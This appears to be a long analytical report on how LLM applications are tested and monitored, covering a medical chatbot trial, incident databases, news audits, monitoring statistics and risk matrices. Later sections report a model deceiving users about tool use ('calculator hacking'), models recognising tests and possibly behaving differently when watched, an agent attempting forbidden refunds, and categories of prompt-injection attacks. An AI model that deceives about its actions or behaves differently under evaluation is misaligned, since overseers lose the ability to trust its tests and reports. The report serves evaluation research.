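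Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems and revised them until they agreed on the right action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the medical conditions that could explain each case. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot running on a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants had to choose an action and name the conditions behind their choice. Each group produced 600 answers.

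The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often a relevant condition appeared at each stage:

| Model | Named by the model alone | Mentioned in the conversation with a participant | Named by the participant afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

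The comparison group did better than all three, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the chatbot users named one, for example, about 47% of the comparison group would have done so.

The choice of action matters more for a patient's safety, and the chatbots made no significant difference to it. Participants chose correctly 43% of the time overall, compared with 56% for the models alone and 20% for random guessing. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

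### Where the correct answers got lost

The table shows that the models named a relevant condition in an average of 95% of cases when tested alone but only 69% in conversation, a drop of about 26 percentage points. Participants' own answers included a relevant condition even less often, by at least another 34 points.

Missing information explains part of the first loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts and found that in 16 of them, the participant's opening message gave only some of the necessary facts. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which steered the reply. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words. The chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and correctly sent the other to emergency care.

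The second loss happened because participants had to choose among suggestions. The models mentioned 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of those were relevant. Participants listed 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were relevant, so they chose only slightly better than by picking from the suggestions at random.

The researchers also ran two tests without human participants, and neither would have predicted these failures. In the first, they scored each model on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on these questions while the people using it scored below 20%. In the second, GPT-4o played the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results varied much less. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients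 chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

The simulated patients' results were also a poor guide to which scenarios real people would find hard. When simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another for choosing an action, real people scored only two to three points higher. For naming conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated. This is a reason for caution about τ-bench and other tests that use simulated customers, although booking a flight may be easier to simulate than describing symptoms.

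The gap between the models and the people partly reflects how the trial measured them. A model tested alone received a full description, written by doctors, that included every important symptom. People at home have no such description to paste in, so the 95% is an upper limit on what the chatbot could achieve with an ideal user. The comparison between the groups is fairer because everyone started from the same text.

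That comparison has limits too. The participants weren't ill, and a person in real pain might describe symptoms more carefully or panic. The significance tests treat the 600 answers in each group as independent, but the answers cover only ten scenarios and most participants gave two. Other scenarios could produce a different gap, and Bean and colleagues expect that results might differ for rare conditions. The researchers replaced 98 participants because a technical fault stopped the chatbot from replying. That was reasonable for a study of advice, but an organisation testing its own application should count a missing reply as a failure.

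### Newer models and trained users

The trial collected its data between August and October 2024, so the models it tested are now two years old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but think it is unclear whether people using them would also do better. A newer model might reduce the first loss by asking about missing symptoms, as doctors do. It might reduce the second by giving one clear recommendation, though that would make its errors more dangerous. Measuring either effect would require another trial with people.

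Much of the later work tests the advice without involving patients. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which recommends how urgently to see a doctor. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* points out that advice that is too relaxed can delay life-saving treatment, while advice that is too cautious mainly adds to the demand for care. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the way a test presents its cases also affects how often such a system appears to fail. That study had no human participants, so it can't show how patients would respond to the advice.

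Studies that do involve people often collect their opinions. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found ten studies of symptom assessment and self-care, which relied mainly on people's reports of their own views and use. Survey respondents were very willing to use chatbots for self-diagnosis, while participants in experiments intended to follow a chatbot's advice less often than a doctor's. Both findings concern intentions, and the medical trial shows that people can have a good impression of a chatbot and still get poor results with it. One participant in that trial trusted the chatbot because "the AI seemed pretty confident".

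Professional training doesn't guarantee better use of AI. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and another in which doctors with an LLM diagnosed only marginally better than doctors without one. In both, the AI alone did better than the professionals using it. AI may be better suited to other tasks. The same paper cites research that rated clinical documents written by LLMs as equal to or better than those written by doctors. A hospital therefore can't assume that a result for diagnosis also applies to writing documents, or the reverse.

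### Output tests and component tests

A trial shows how often the whole system fails, but not always which part to improve. Singapore's 2026 starter kit for testing LLM applications distinguishes *output tests*, which grade the application's final output, from *component tests*, which examine its parts. In 2025, the AI Verify Foundation, which Singapore's government set up, ran a pilot that paired organisations using generative AI with specialist testing firms.

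The maintenance assistant shows why both are useful. Suppose that its search finds the right passage for 90% of questions. With that passage, the model answers correctly 95% of the time, and without it, 10% of the time. An output test would then find an accuracy of

$$0.90\times0.95+0.10\times0.10=86.5\%$$

Based on the component figures, a perfect search would raise accuracy to 95%, while a model that never misread a correct passage would raise it only to 91%. Money is therefore better spent on improving the search, provided the newly found passages are no harder for the model to read than the others.

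Component tests can't replace the output test, because parts that pass separately may still fail together. But the output test doesn't measure what users do after reading the assistant's reply. If 86.5% of replies are correct, and technicians carry out the right procedure after 90% of correct replies and 20% of wrong ones, the share of jobs done correctly is $0.865\times0.90+0.135\times0.20$, or about 81%. The medical trial suggests that the drop from correct replies to correct actions can be far larger.

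### TEVV-Athlon

In August 2026, NIST published a draft method for deciding which of these tests to run, and comments on it closed on 6 October. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes how an organisation can build its own assessment, in which "Events" and "Tools" produce data on "Blocks" that relate to the concepts it wants to measure. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.

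Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists the four stages as articulate and organise, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesise and interrogate. For the maintenance assistant, they could work as follows:

1. **Articulate and organise.** The company wants to know whether technicians make fewer mistakes with the assistant than with the ordinary document library. It decides this before it chooses any test.
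2. **Define and construct.** A mistake means carrying out a wrong or outdated procedure. Engineers prepare realistic jobs on training equipment, and randomly assign each technician to the assistant or the library.
3. **Apply and measure.** Each group completes 200 jobs. In a separate exercise, engineers plant 50 wrong answers in the assistant's replies and count how many the technicians notice.
4. **Synthesise and interrogate.** The company works out what the results support and what it didn't test.

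Suppose that technicians make mistakes in 10% of jobs with the library and 5% with the assistant. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.1 to 10.1 percentage points. It narrowly includes zero, so chance could still explain the difference. With 400 jobs in each group and the same percentages, the interval would run from 1.4 to 8.6 points. Both intervals would be wider if they accounted for the similarity between jobs done by the same technician.

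If the technicians notice 30 of the 50 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 60%, with a Wilson interval from 46% to 72%. The true rate in daily work is probably lower, because people who meet many errors in one session become more watchful.

Marks, who advises companies on risk and compliance, approves of having no standard list of tests. He reports that NIST's draft warns about Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. A company that must reach a benchmark score may tune its system to that benchmark and learn little about how well the system does its real work. The draft recommends using several complementary methods and testing in real conditions.

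The same flexibility has a drawback that Marks doesn't discuss. Two vendors could follow the method, choose different objectives and produce results that can't be compared. A vendor could also choose objectives that its product meets easily. A buyer should therefore ask to see the objectives and the definition of failure, and check that the vendor fixed both before testing began.

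## Records from deployed systems

Even a trial with recruited users takes place under conditions that the testers arranged. Once people use an application for their own purposes, evidence comes from incident reports, outsiders who put sample questions to the live service, and the operator's logs. Incident reports rarely include the total number of uses, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

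### Incident reports and court cases

Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees. In 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund a larger sum, part of its fee of about A$440,000, because its report for the Australian government contained references to works that don't exist and an invented court quotation, apparently produced by AI. Neither sum includes staff time, legal costs or damage to reputation. Pan and colleagues use both cases to show that failures extend beyond the model to the service around it.

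The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists court decisions in cases where generative AI produced false material, usually citations. The list had 1,174 cases in late March 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a custody fight over an old dog* (2026). By 10 October it had 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026).

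Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis by the firm LawDistrict of 3,609 AI errors in court filings. About 53% were citations of cases that don't exist, 26% misdescribed real cases and 20% were false quotations. People without a lawyer were responsible for 60% of the US cases. Recorded fines exceeded $1.15 million.

### Why a count is not a rate

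US courts produced 574 of these cases in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025, which is 2.2 times as many per month. If the monthly number of filings prepared with AI also grew 2.2 times, the risk per filing didn't change, but if that number grew fivefold, the risk fell by more than half. We can't tell from the database how the risk changed, because nobody records how many filings people prepare with AI.

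Pan and colleagues show how much the missing number can matter with their data on self-driving cars, where companies had to report the miles driven:

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% |

Waymo had nearly four times as many disengagements as Zoox, but Zoox's rate per mile was seven times as high. For an LLM application, the equivalent of miles could be requests, hours of work or tool calls.

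The same problem affects comparisons between legal tools. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that most of the false material came from mainstream chatbots, particularly ChatGPT, and that the data suggests specialised legal tools are more reliable. That may be true, but ChatGPT would also produce the most false material if far more people used it. A test with a known number of questions is better evidence. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that retrieve documents gave false material 17% to 33% of the time.

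Counts of lawsuits over AI are even harder to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, notes that filing rates reflect the legal market's response to AI as much as the underlying harm. A successful claim can encourage more lawsuits even if the product is getting safer.

### How reporting bias works

The Los Angeles Times describes a custody dispute in which one lawyer cited two invented cases. The opposing firm didn't notice and cited them too, including in a draft order that a judge signed. Eugene Volokh, a law professor at UCLA, guesses that thousands of invented citations may go unnoticed.

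*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six filters between a harm and a public database. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, make a record that survives, and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the incident must fit its definition. If half of the harms that reach each filter pass it, about 16 in 1,000 enter the database, compared with 262 if 80% pass. Two equally harmful products could therefore differ 17-fold in recorded incidents.

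Dramatic harm to an English-speaking consumer with money and a lawyer is likely to pass all six filters. The framework's contrasting example is a credit model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where English isn't the main language. Each person loses a little, nobody sues, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the problem. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce a single event to report.

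Some of the bias comes from who reports the incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) gets its largest block of records from one independent research site. A vendor that discloses its failures also looks worse than one that hides them. The registry counts a malware campaign as one record, however many victims it had. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that companies' own figures, such as the number of accounts they ban, rise when they invest in detection.

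Researchers can correct some of the bias in incident counts. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides counts by a proxy for use, adjusts for public attention with Google search data, and allows for late reports. If only 60% of incidents normally reach a database within three months, 60 reports in the latest quarter suggest about 100 incidents. Without the adjustment for late reports, incidents would nearly always appear to have fallen in the most recent period.

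When the share of incidents that get reported is unknown, a range reflects the uncertainty better than one corrected number. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends bounds that widen with the share of incidents that go unreported. If between 50% and 95% of incidents go unreported, 100 reports could represent 200 to 2,000 incidents. Calculating an incident rate would also require the number of uses.

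Incident reports are much better for finding out what can go wrong. One report is enough to show that a failure is possible, and a detailed one describes the sequence of events that led to it. An organisation can turn that sequence into a test of its own application and measure how often the failure occurs there.

### Sampled audits of live services

An auditor who chooses the questions knows how many there were and can calculate a rate. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In the study, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of four AI assistants the same 30 news questions, translated into their own languages. The questions were drawn from ones that audiences had asked, and each began with a request to use the broadcaster's material where possible. The broadcasters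 collected the answers in May and June 2025, and their journalists rated 2,709 of them for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and added opinion.

They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. The 45% therefore includes answers with no significant accuracy problem. Gemini raised the overall rate considerably. It had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing, compared with about 34% for the other three products combined.

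The usual formula gives a margin of error of about two percentage points either way for 2,709 answers, but this is too narrow for news questions in general because the answers cover only 30 questions. Significant issues other than sourcing affected 48% of the answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, so a different set of questions could have given a noticeably different overall figure. The journalists were also judging how competitors for their audience had used their own organisations' work, so ratings by people outside the news industry would be a useful check.

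The EBU was still citing these figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then PBC, a Polish press research company, had repeated the study on a smaller scale, putting 60 queries to each of three assistants. The table compares its results, reported in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026), with the original ones.

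| Answers with at least one significant issue | EBU and BBC, 2025 | Polish study, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 57% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 55% |
| Copilot | 37% | not tested |
| Perplexity | 30% | 25% |
| All assistants | 45% | 46% |

The close match between the totals, which Markowska takes as confirmation, is partly a coincidence. ChatGPT did much worse than in the first study and Gemini did much better. The margin of error on each Polish figure, at most 13 points, is too small to explain either change. Different questions, newer versions or different scoring could have contributed.

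PBC probably scored sources differently from the EBU and BBC. Markowska's table lists "no sources" for Gemini instead of a percentage for sourcing problems, and the overall 27% is the average for the other two assistants. The EBU and BBC counted an answer without sources as a significant issue. If PBC had applied that rule to Gemini, its rate could have been far above 57%.

Accuracy also depends on the task, and finding today's local news is evidently harder for chatbots than answering a well-covered question about world politics. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* (2026) describes how Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor, asked seven chatbots every day for a month for Quebec's five most important news events, with links. Of 839 links, 311 led to an article, and the chatbot's summary matched only 142 of those articles.

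A single audit also misses changes over time. The BBC compared its results from two rounds and found that the share of answers with a significant issue had fallen from 51% to 37%. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were reliable, but some chatbots presented old figures as current or gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Daily repetition can show when an answer changed, but outsiders usually can't tell whether the model, its instructions or its search results caused the change.

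### Monitoring by the operator

An operator's logs record every request, but people can read only some of them. Suppose the maintenance assistant answers 10,000 questions a month and technicians flag 100 of the replies. Engineers read all 100 and find 60 wrong. They also read 200 replies drawn at random from the other 9,900 and find 4 wrong. The estimated failure rate is

$$\frac{60+9{,}900\times\frac{4}{200}}{10{,}000}=2.6\%$$

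with a 95% range of roughly 1.4% to 5.6%. Using only the flagged replies would have given 0.6%, and dividing all 64 errors by the 300 replies read would have given 21%. Flags are an efficient way to find errors, but the random sample is what reveals the errors that nobody noticed.

Logs should also include failures that a control stopped. Suppose a refund agent attempts 40 forbidden refunds in 10,000 requests and a permission check blocks 38 of them. The agent's failure rate is 0.4%, and 5% of its failures cost money. If the log contains only the two refunds that were paid, the operator can't tell whether the agent rarely fails or the check blocks most of its failures, and won't know that removing the check would multiply the losses by 20. *Quantifying Automation Risk* notes that aviation has mature reporting of such near misses, while AI in healthcare and content moderation has nothing as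 standardised.

*Drift* is a change over time in what users ask or in how well the system answers. Pan and colleagues recommend monitoring both. Software can compare the meaning of this month's questions with last month's, using the same lists of numbers that a document search uses. The operator can also track refusals, corrections by staff and errors in sampled replies. A fixed set of check questions helps to tell the two kinds of drift apart, because if the assistant starts to fail questions that it used to answer correctly, a change in the technicians' questions can't be the reason.

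Repeated checks also produce false alarms. A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of producing at least one in a year. A stricter weekly limit avoids most of these but can miss a slow decline, so engineers often add up small differences over time instead, using methods such as the cumulative sum (CUSUM).

Suppose reviewers read 200 replies a week and normally find four errors. A doubled failure rate would produce eight, and six is halfway between. Each week, the operator adds the number of errors minus six to a running total, resets the total to zero if it is negative, and investigates if it exceeds eight. Weeks with 7, 9, 8 and 9 errors give totals of 1, 4, 6 and 9, which triggers an investigation in the fourth week. A weekly limit of about ten errors, three standard deviations above normal, would not have triggered one. Lowering the threshold of eight would detect the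 change sooner but cause more false alarms.

These calculations assume that errors occur independently, but errors often cluster, for instance when one outdated document affects many replies. Waymo's monthly disengagement counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. When Pan and colleagues allowed for this, the standard error of the monthly trend rose from 0.011 to 0.016, and the apparent improvement of 2.1% a month was no longer distinguishable from chance.

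### Why changes make old results expire

Test results apply only to the configuration that was tested, so an operator can't add an old version's results to a new version's. Suppose the maintenance assistant has passed 3,000 independent tests, which puts the upper limit on its failure rate at 0.1%. The vendor then replaces the model, and the new version passes 100 tests, which puts its limit at 3%. Including the old tests would lower the limit to just below 0.1%, but that figure would describe a mixture of the old and new systems.

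A corrected procedure mainly affects replies for which the system retrieves it, while a new model or a new standing instruction can affect any reply. The operator should therefore record which versions of the procedures, model and standing instructions were used for each reply. Pan and colleagues suggest treating every change as a repair and comparing the failure rate before and after it.

Rates of misbehaviour can also change while the model stays the same. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured misbehaviour by OpenAI's GPT-5 models in ChatGPT. For the typical type of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while a single model was in service than between one model and the next, although the largest changes were between models. OpenAI also changed the standing instructions during these periods, which may explain part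 of the variation. An approval based only on tests before launch can therefore become unreliable even if the vendor never announces a new model.

### Whether tests before release predict rates in use

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, mainly wanted to know whether they could forecast these rates before release. Their method replays real conversations with the new model:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
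2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use an LLM judge to label each type of misbehaviour, and treat its share of the replies as the forecast.
4. After release, apply the same judge to the new model's real replies and compare the two rates.

Researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 types of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, though the method included an update they made after the release.

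Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay's forecasts got the direction right 92% of the time on the types that allowed a comparison with OpenAI's older tests. Those tests, built from prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, got it right 54% of the time, little better than chance. Difficult prompts are useful for finding weaknesses, but this result is a strong reason not to treat their scores as forecasts.

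Replay did less well against the simple forecast that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, replay was closer on 11 of the 20 types and no better on average. It was closer on 8 of the 11 types whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the other 9. Replay therefore helps most when behaviour changes a lot, which is also when a forecast is most valuable, but nobody knows in advance which types will change that much.

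The largest forecast error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real service. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

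Forecasts and the rates measured after release had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some types of misbehaviour are far more common than others, so even a forecast that only ranked them roughly could correlate well. If the judge misses half of all violations both before and after release, the two rates will still agree, but both will be half the true rate. The study left out business customers, conversations with attached files and traffic from other companies' applications.

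Replays can easily miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Agents are also hard to test because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another LLM imitate the tools instead. At first, a model that compared real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulating LLM could consult the original session, the code, past tool replies and read-only services, this rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing. This shows that the simulation was realistic enough to pass one model's comparison, but not that forecasts for agents are accurate.

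Outside evaluators generally can't get conversations from deployed systems because they are private, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues tried using WildChat instead, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts correctly identified which of two models would do better 64% of the time. An organisation with its own logs can use those, if its privacy rules allow it. Before it changes the maintenance assistant's model, it can replay 1,000 past questions with the new one, then compare the forecast with the actual results a month later. Williams and colleagues propose that developers publish the same comparison in their system cards.

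### Evaluation awareness

A test can also mislead if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently. OpenAI writes that this ability to recognise tests, called *evaluation awareness*, has already influenced the results of some tests of models' behaviour.

Williams and colleagues gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 complete records of the model's work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy classified as tests 98.9% to 100% of the records from ordinary tests and 5.38% of real conversations. Most of these judgements seemed to be based on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. Replayed conversations were much harder to tell from real ones.

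Suppose, as an extreme example, that a model classifies 99% of test cases and 5% of real requests as tests. It never misbehaves in those cases, but does in 2% of the others. Its failure rate would be 0.02% in testing and 1.9% in use, 95 times as high.

GPT-5.2's results don't show that it behaves differently when it is being tested. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, or may notice without changing its behaviour. When the researchers searched the model's written reasoning instead of asking it, they found explicit statements that it was being tested. These appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from two groups of tests for misaligned behaviour, and in 0.018% of real conversations. Those figures may be too low, because a model can use information that it never writes down. Awareness of being tested is more likely to affect whether a model follows a rule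 than whether it knows a torque value, so it is a greater concern for tests of safety than for tests of factual accuracy.

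## Methods that turn test results into a risk level

A manager who knows how often an application fails still has to decide whether that is too often for the job. Organisations have five main ways to judge this: sort uses into grades, combine test scores into an index, simulate financial losses, ask experts for probabilities, or ask an insurer for a price. Each method requires an estimate of how bad a failure would be, which tests rarely measure.

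| Method | Main inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Grades and tiers | Judgements about consequences, autonomy and data | A label, such as "high" |
| Composite score | Several test results and a rule for combining them | One number on a fixed scale |
| Monetary simulation | Failure or attack rates and ranges of possible loss | An expected loss and the chance of larger ones |
| Expert elicitation | Benchmark scores and experts' judgement | A probability with a range |
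| Insurance | Test results, questionnaires and past claims | A premium, a limit or an exclusion |

### Grades and tiers

Banks have graded their models for years, and their supervisors have had to decide whether the same system should cover LLMs. A footnote to SR 26-2, the US guidance on model risk, excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", but makes each bank responsible for choosing suitable governance and controls for whatever the guidance doesn't cover. The Federal Reserve adds that banks won't face criticism merely for departing from the guidance, but that supervisors may act on unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks must still address the risks of generative AI.

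The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies would "in the near future" ask for information on banks' use of AI. In mid-June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described that request as a plan. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* covers a separate request for comments on how the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) examines banks' computer systems.

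On 4 November 2026, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The federal government now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) calls it the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator. The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves, but it shows how an examiner might grade an LLM application.

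Under the OCC's framework, an examiner assesses each use case separately, and the result is one of four tiers. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the factors include the consequence of a decision, whether anyone can reverse it, its effect on customers and finances, the system's autonomy and permissions, the sensitivity of the data, and how well the bank can explain the output. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains that Tier 4, the lowest, is for uses that people fully control and that expose no customer or financial data. Tier 1 is for systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or finances. The OCC gives real-time credit decisions as an example of Tier 1, and AI-assisted underwriting and messages that an agent sends to customers as examples of Tier 2,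 according to *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), published by Legal 500.

A more sophisticated model doesn't automatically get a higher tier. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the OCC prescribes neither a scoring formula nor a fixed set of controls for each tier. This fits the OCC's stated intention to limit numerical thresholds in its guidance generally.

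None of the listed factors is a measured failure rate, so a customer service agent could be in the same tier whether it gets 1% or 10% of answers wrong. The tier indicates how much testing and oversight the use may need, and the test results then help show whether the controls are good enough. This order is sensible, but it means a bank can't use the tiers to turn a test result into a risk level.

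State regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own framework for supervising AI, dated 16 September. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that it contains questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners. A bank needs a current inventory of its AI tools to grade them all, and Mondaq's *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework* says that examiners will check whether it has one that includes tools built into products it buys.

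The UK's main document, *Model risk management principles for banks*, is older and broader. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) published it in 2023 as supervisory statement SS1/23. It does not exclude generative AI, and it defines a model widely enough to include some systems with qualitative output, so an LLM can fall within it. The PRA expects banks to assign models to tiers by materiality and complexity, and to concentrate validation on the higher tiers. Complexity counts towards the tier in the UK, whereas the OCC's framework puts more weight on consequences and autonomy.

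Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and will require their providers to declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but Article 15 doesn't require anyone to calculate it.

| Document | Does it cover LLMs? | What it asks for | Does it require a risk number? |
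|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 (US) | No | Oversight in proportion to a model's risk | No |
| OCC framework (US) | Yes, as a guide for examiners | Judgement of each use case, with four illustrative tiers | No |
| SS1/23 (UK) | Yes, if the system meets its definition of a model | Tiers based on materiality and complexity | No |
| Article 15 (EU) | Yes, if the system is high-risk | Appropriate performance and declared accuracy | No, only an accuracy figure |

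In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, financial firms rated 62% of their AI uses as low in materiality and 16% as high. The survey is two years old and covers all kinds of AI. The firms also graded themselves, so it doesn't show whether the grades were right.

More recent press reports, based on unnamed sources, mostly describe supervisors asking about controls, and a bank could answer all the reported questions without estimating the probability of a loss. CNA reports that US examiners ask banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending and sanctions screening, and to say whether they have "kill switches". By October, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), the questions included how banks limit AI agents, track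 their decisions and shut them down.

A record showing that high-tier uses lose more money than low-tier uses under the same controls would be good evidence for a tier system. The OCC's framework is too new to have such a record.

### How a risk matrix can reverse the order of two risks

Many organisations grade risks with a *risk matrix*, a grid with likelihood on one side, severity on the other and a grade in each cell. Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that such a grid can give the smaller of two risks the higher grade.

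A risk matrix can grade a smaller risk above a larger one because each cell covers a wide range of likelihoods and losses. Suppose a company calls a yearly likelihood "medium" from 1% to 10% and "high" above that, and calls a loss "moderate" from €10,000 to €100,000. For moderate losses, its matrix grades the risk as medium if the likelihood is medium and high if the likelihood is high. An application with an 11% chance of losing €11,000 then gets a high grade, although its expected loss is only €1,210. Another with a 9% chance of losing €95,000 gets a medium grade, although its expected loss is €8,550, about seven times as much.

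Cox also found that a matrix can do worse than random guessing when likely events tend to be mild and unlikely ones severe. A four-cell grid is enough to show this. Likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1. A risk is low if both are below 0.5, high if both are above 0.5, and medium otherwise.

| Use | Likelihood | Severity | Grade | Likelihood × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |
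| B | 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |

The use with the low grade carries more than twice the risk of either of the others. This is a concern for AI agents if, as Pan and colleagues expect, many of their failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic.

With no data at all, a rough grade may be better than a calculation that looks exact, and defenders of the matrix can argue that people use it because they lack good numbers. But anyone who puts an application in the "1% to 10%" band has already made a numerical estimate, and could write it next to the grade. A manager who saw "9% a year, €95,000" beside "11% a year, €11,000" would not be misled by the colours of the cells. A matrix is also less likely to cause harm if people use it only to decide which uses to examine first, and don't treat the grade as the result of that examination.

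### Composite scores

A composite score replaces the grade with a number on a fixed scale. The evaluator runs several tests, converts the results to the same scale, and combines them, usually with a weighted average. NIST's ARIA index instead takes the highest of its three levels.

The AI Model Risk Index from Lakera, a company that sells security products for AI systems, is a commercial example. Lakera attacks each model in simulated applications such as customer support and document search, through the user's messages or through instructions hidden in outside material. It then scores the model in each category of attack, from 0 if the model resisted every attack to 100 if it failed every time.

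The index is therefore close to an attack success rate, and it leaves out most of model risk. In Lakera's example of a failure, an attacker persuades a bank's support chatbot to write a haiku about chemistry. Lakera reasonably points out that a model that breaks this rule may break others. But the haiku would cost the bank far less than an unauthorised payment could. The index also doesn't depend on how many attackers the bank will face or how much money the chatbot can move.

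Combining the categories causes a further problem. Lakera publishes scores for two unnamed models:

| Category | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Evading the application's rules through direct messages | 84.0 | 67.0 |
| Adding unwanted output through hidden instructions | 78.7 | 100.0 |
| Disrupting the service so that it fails legitimate users | 50.0 | 100.0 |
| Plain average | 70.9 | 89.0 |

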